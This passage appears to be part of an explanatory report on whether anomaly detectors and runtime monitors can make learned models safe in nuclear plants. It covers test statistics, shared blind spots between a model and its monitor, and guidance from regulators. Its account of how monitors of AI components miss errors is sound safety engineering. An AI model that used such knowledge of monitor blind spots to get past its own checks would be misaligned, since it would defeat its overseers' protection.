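The chance of protection is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so 410 events get past the detector and the plant needs another safeguard against them. A perfect detector would raise the chance only to 66%. To stop nine events in ten, every premise would need a probability of about 98%. For comparison, IEC 61508, the main international standard for functional safety, defines four levels of reliability for safety functions. Even at the lowest level, a function that seldom has to act must fail on fewer than one demand in ten.

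Engineers can't simply multiply these percentages from separate studies. Suppose half of all dangerous events are sudden pipe breaks, which the detector always flags but too late to act, and the other half are slow leaks, which leave enough time to act but are never flagged. One study could find that the detector flags half of all events, and another that half leave enough time to act. Multiplying the two gives 25% protection, but the detector would not give engineers time to act on any of these events.

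Timing needs its own test, because a detection rate counts late flags as successes. In the cooling loop, the water might reach its limit 30 minutes after the pump starts losing flow. If the detector takes 12 minutes to raise a flag, the crew takes 15 to measure the flow and the shutdown takes five, the shutdown finishes two minutes too late. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots, recommends that designers set a response deadline for each condition they monitor and name the person or system responsible for resolving it. It also warns that monitors can fail through stale data, wrong thresholds or service interruptions. A detector that is out of service 5% of the time can flag at most about 95% of events.

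### Evidence for the complete chain

Most studies test only part of this argument. At Cooper, the archived temperatures revealed one fan's failure eight days ahead, but nobody had to diagnose the fault or respond to it. In the feedwater-heater study, the program identified the right heaters and the plant operator confirmed the diagnosis, but this is little evidence that a crew would have acted safely on it. The volunteers on the simulated formaldehyde plant had to respond, but only to faults with known procedures.

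Some power plants have gone through the whole sequence, including the Midwestern utility that Power Magazine describes. These cases show that the sequence can work for ordinary wear and damage, but most involved problems that were far from causing an accident. Estimating the probability that it works would also require a count of the similar problems that the software missed.

A better trial would put control-room crews in a simulator with the detector and the advisory system running. Someone outside the project would introduce a fault that neither the crews nor the developers expected, and the trial would succeed only if the plant ended in a safe state. Each fault would allow few trials, because a crew can be unprepared for it only once and a plant may have only half a dozen crews.

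### What 300 successful tests show

If a detector misses a share p of dangerous events, its chance of passing n independent tests without a miss is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 299, the probability of a perfect record is just under 5%, and it is lower for higher miss rates. If a detector misses nothing in 299 tests, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that its true miss rate is below 1%. The table gives the number of tests needed for other rates.

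| Miss rate to rule out | Tests needed, all without a miss |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A single miss raises the number of tests needed for the 1% claim from 299 to 473. The same formula applies to the trial with crews. If six crews each face the fault once and all succeed, the result supports only the claim that the failure rate is below 39%.

The tests behind a claimed miss rate have to be independent. KAERI's test with withheld accidents used 1,116 overlapping windows from 36 simulated steam line breaks. A perfect score on 1,116 independent tests would support a miss rate below 0.3%, but the fairer figure is below 8%, which is what a perfect score on 36 would support.

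The test cases also have to resemble the events the detector will face, in roughly the right proportions. For a worn fan bearing, engineers can come close by testing different degrees of wear in different seasons. They can't sample unanticipated failures this way, because any failure they can put on a test list is one they have anticipated. Running the same fault more times doesn't help either, since 300 simulations of one leak only show how well the detector catches that leak. For measuring how many *kinds* of failure the detector catches, the 20 faults in the Tennessee Eastman process count as 20 tests. Catching all 20 would support the claim that it misses fewer than 14% of the kinds of failure that can occur, but only if the 20 were a random selection from everything that can go wrong in the plant. In fact, the designers of the test problem chose them.

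Operators could instead wait for real surprises. If each of 30 identical plants had one a year, collecting 300 would take ten years. Collecting 300 core melts would take 1.5 million reactor-years at the historical rate of one in 5,000 reactor-years. The detector would also have to stay the same throughout. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which a British safety consultancy wrote for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), points out that test results apply only to the version tested. Retraining can introduce errors that seem unrelated to the change. In *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), a summary of exercises in which regulators and companies examined proposed uses of AI, ONR is a little more flexible. It wants operators to assess the effect of each change but doesn't expect every change to require complete revalidation.

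The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators expect even less assurance from testing than the formula gives. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024) states that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, and that testing alone can't give significant assurance for most AI systems. Adelard gives one reason: a network's output can change abruptly between two tested inputs. This is a strong objection to testing a few chosen points and assuming that everything in between is fine, but a weaker one to testing a large random sample, because the formula doesn't assume that the output changes smoothly. However, the sample has to come from the conditions the plant will meet, and nobody knows what those are for unforeseen failures.

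### The case for withheld-class tests

The best argument for the withheld-class test is that a plant has a limited number of pumps, valves, pipes and instruments, which tend to leak, block, stick, wear or drift. A failure that nobody imagined will often be a new combination of these faults, and many such combinations will affect the same flows, pressures and temperatures as known faults. If a detector catches leaks, blockages and stuck valves without having trained on any of them, it is reasonable to expect it to catch many other faults. The test is also good at exposing weak detectors. At KAERI, it showed that one choice of activation function cut the detection rate to 38%.

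The withheld faults, however, are ones that somebody either noticed when they occurred or could imagine and simulate, so they are more likely than average to leave clear traces in the measurements. The unanticipated failures may include more that develop slowly, affect quantities the plant doesn't measure, or begin with a mistake by the staff.

For example, a detector might catch 99% of the unforeseen failures that resemble the withheld ones and 40% of those that do not. If one unforeseen failure in ten does not resemble the withheld ones, the detector misses about 7% of unforeseen failures overall. If half do not, it misses about 30%. Withheld-class tests cannot measure this proportion.

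Engineers can make the test harder by withholding every leak instead of just one, and by letting an outside team choose the faults after the developers have frozen the detector. Advice from the International Atomic Energy Agency supports this. Its *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (September 2025) warns that developers may train on published benchmarks, which compromises the independence of the test. This is a particular risk with the Tennessee Eastman data, which researchers have used for decades. The agency also advises against testing on artificial data alone and against assuming anything about performance outside the tested range.

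### When the model and the detector share a blind spot

A detector that checks the learned model has to catch the model's errors, and the overall risk depends on how often the two fail together:

P(wrong and unflagged) = P(wrong) × P(unflagged | wrong)

If the model is wrong 1% of the time and an independent detector misses 5% of those errors, 5 in 10,000 recommendations will be wrong and reach the operator without a warning. If the model and the detector learned from the same incomplete data and the detector misses 50% of the errors, that number rises to 50 in 10,000, even though the model's error rate is unchanged.

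Ordinary tests may underestimate how many of the model's errors the detector misses. For example, half of the errors might have everyday causes, such as noise, and the detector might miss 5% of these. The other half might come from a defect in the shared data, and the detector might miss 95% of them. The detector would then miss 50% of all errors, but engineers who test it only with everyday errors would measure a miss rate of 5%.

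A novelty detector trained on the same data as the plant model may still flag an operating mode because those data lack it. Misleading data are worse than a missing mode, because the model and the detector can then both learn to treat a fouled heat exchanger as healthy. Both also fail when the data leave out a quantity that matters, such as the impurity in the distillation column's feed.

Adelard takes a harsher view of monitors for unfamiliar data. Because they depend on the training data, they have many of the same assurance problems as the model they check, and for now they "should not be heavily relied upon". Adelard also warns against reading a network's confidence score as a probability. A monitor based on that score is usually part of the AI component or depends on its outputs, so both can easily be wrong at the same time. This second warning applies widely. The first seems too broad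 for simple gaps in the data, which monitors for unfamiliar data can detect because they depend on that data.

There are several ways to make the detector more independent, and each leaves something in common:

| Measure | Example | What the two may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Separate data | Train the detector on another year, or on a similar plant | Fouling that was present in both records |
| Separate methods | Use PCA to check a neural network | The same sensors and training data |
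| Physics-based check | Compare the prediction with a heat balance | The same flow meter, or a wrong assumption about the coolant |

Multiplying detectors' individual miss rates overstates how much combining them helps. Two detectors that each miss 5% of dangerous events would together miss only 0.25% if they failed independently. But if one faulty flow meter defeats both in 2% of dangerous events, the pair misses at least 2%. The most independent detector to add is usually a heat balance with its own instruments.

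Engineers can estimate how strongly the failures are linked by collecting the model's wrong outputs and counting how many the detector flagged. To support a claim that the detector misses fewer than 5% of them, they need 59 independent wrong outputs, all flagged. If the model is wrong 1% of the time, they must check about 5,900 outputs against the truth to find that many. The result covers only errors that this check could recognise.

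The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC paper mentions the risk of common-cause failure when several reactor sites use the same AI system. If ten plants run identical detectors, they could all miss the same unforeseen fault.

### Standards and regulators in late 2026

Functional-safety standards for learned software are still being developed. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is a technical report, so it provides information but sets no requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. An advisory system in a plant with an ordinary trip system is closest to the second case. A newer series, TS 22440, will give guidance on the same subjects. ISO/IEC closed comments on the draft of the third part, a set of example applications, on 11 April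 2026.

In the United States, the NRC reviewed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, and reported in October 2024 that they were generally sufficient to accommodate AI, though some areas might need clarification. Nuclear Engineering International lists software for safety-related applications among the gaps because the existing guides, though adequate, may need complementary guidance. An operator can therefore apply to use AI under the existing rules, but the NRC's finding doesn't itself give any particular detector credit. After an executive order of 29 September 2026, the agency's pages now use the term "super intelligence", which covers the same technologies as before, according to the NRC's *Super Intelligence* page.

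The joint principles of the three regulators aren't requirements either. They sort AI systems by the consequences of failure and by how far people can check the output before acting on it. An advisory system that proposes maintenance for next month is easy to check. If a system recommends a valve setting during an accident, the operator may still make the decision but have no time to verify the advice. In that case, the regulators' criterion places the system with the more autonomous ones, which must either work properly or have more robust equipment to limit the harm when they fail.

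The official documents agree more about unfamiliar inputs than they first appear to. The three regulators suggest automated monitoring because a model in service may receive data that its training data didn't represent. ONR adds that even an unintended shift in the data can invalidate earlier assurance. In research for ONR, Adelard cautions against relying heavily on the monitors meant to detect such a shift. A plant's operator can follow all of this advice by installing a detector and keeping safeguards that work without it.

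The British documents are the most explicit about how much protection can be claimed. According to ONR's summary of research it commissioned, nobody has yet found a suitable way to assure AI whose failure would have serious consequences. The research also found that the nuclear industry can successfully use AI alongside other technology in many applications. ONR now sees signs that a suitable system design could allow developers to demonstrate adequate safety in some cases, although the document isn't a formal regulatory position.

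Adelard describes three ways to justify an AI component: the plant can tolerate its failure, other parts of the system prevent the harm, or the component removes greater risks than it creates. The first argument could justify a detector in an advisory system if the protection system covers all the harm that bad advice could cause. It doesn't apply where bad advice could cause harm without exceeding the protection system's limits, for example by wearing out a pump the plant will need later.

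The IAEA similarly recommends limiting what an AI system can do, providing backup systems, and isolating the AI from safety-critical equipment such as reactor control. It also notes that a person who accepts every recommendation isn't acting as a safeguard. Its guidance doesn't represent a consensus of member states, and in April 2026 the agency was still preparing a further document on safety and security.

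OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* describes an international exercise in which regulators, operators and developers worked through a hypothetical case of AI that looks for anomalies in a plant's live data, which is almost exactly the use considered here. They saw potential for earlier detection and better safety margins, but concluded that for uses with high safety implications, an AI system's ability to explain its output isn't sufficient and defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection, remains essential. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) adds that participants proposed setting tight boundaries to keep the software within the conditions it was trained on, verifying the data independently, and confirming the output with fixed rules or physical models. The exercise shows what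 regulators and industry would want to see, but it didn't measure how well any detector performs.

### Extra layer or false assurance

Supporters see a detector as a way to make an unreliable model usable. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) argues that a learned model can't guarantee safety on its own but may achieve a statistical guarantee with a runtime monitor, which checks it during use. A monitor that rejected every input would make the model perfectly safe but useless. A practical monitor would come with two figures: the confidence that it has classified an input correctly as safe or unsafe, and the probability that it can classify a future input confidently. Both figures are useful in familiar conditions but much less informative about an unforeseen failure, because the tests used to estimate them can't include it.

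An earlier review, *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), also describes monitors as safety nets around an unsafe component. It notes that methods for recognising abnormal activity inside a network are still being researched and that their reliability isn't guaranteed.

Critics worry that the detector only moves the problem elsewhere. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023) reports interviews with people who develop safety-critical systems with machine learning. One objected that safety had "moved from the model to the monitor", where it didn't belong. Four said they could treat the model only as a black box, without access to its internal states. The interviews also showed that the unclear relation between a model's confidence and its correctness made it hard to specify what a monitor should check.

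The greater danger is that a plant gives up other protection because it has a detector. The participants in the NEA exercise considered using AI to justify running a reactor closer to its limits, and insisted on diverse and redundant barriers for that use. With the 59% protection from the earlier example, 41% of dangerous events still get past the detector. If running closer to the limits makes such events 2.5 times as frequent, the number that get through is 2.5 × 41% = 103% of the original total, slightly more than with no detector and the original operating limits. Postponing valve tests or reducing the number of operators could have the same effect.

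A detector can add risk even if nobody removes a safeguard. False alarms take up operators' time, and an unnecessary shutdown puts demands on the protection system. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) therefore proposes measuring the safety a monitor adds, the hazard that remains and the availability lost. For example, a detector might check 1,000 recommendations, ten of them dangerously wrong, and flag six of those ten along with 50 sound ones. A supplier could truthfully claim that 60% fewer dangerous recommendations reach the operator without a warning, even though four still do and about nine in ten flags are false.

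The case for adding anomaly detection as an extra layer is strongest when the plant keeps its protection system, equipment tests, staffing and operating margins unchanged. If the detector then misses a failure, the plant is usually about as safe as it was before, provided that operators don't treat the absence of an alarm as proof that the plant is healthy. This holds even if the miss rate for unforeseen failures is unknown, but relaxing another safeguard would require knowing the miss rate. Engineers can measure it for a specific fault, such as a fouled pump screen, by testing the complete chain with independent sensors and real crews. They can't measure it for failures that nobody has anticipated, so a safety case should give the detector no numerical credit against them.
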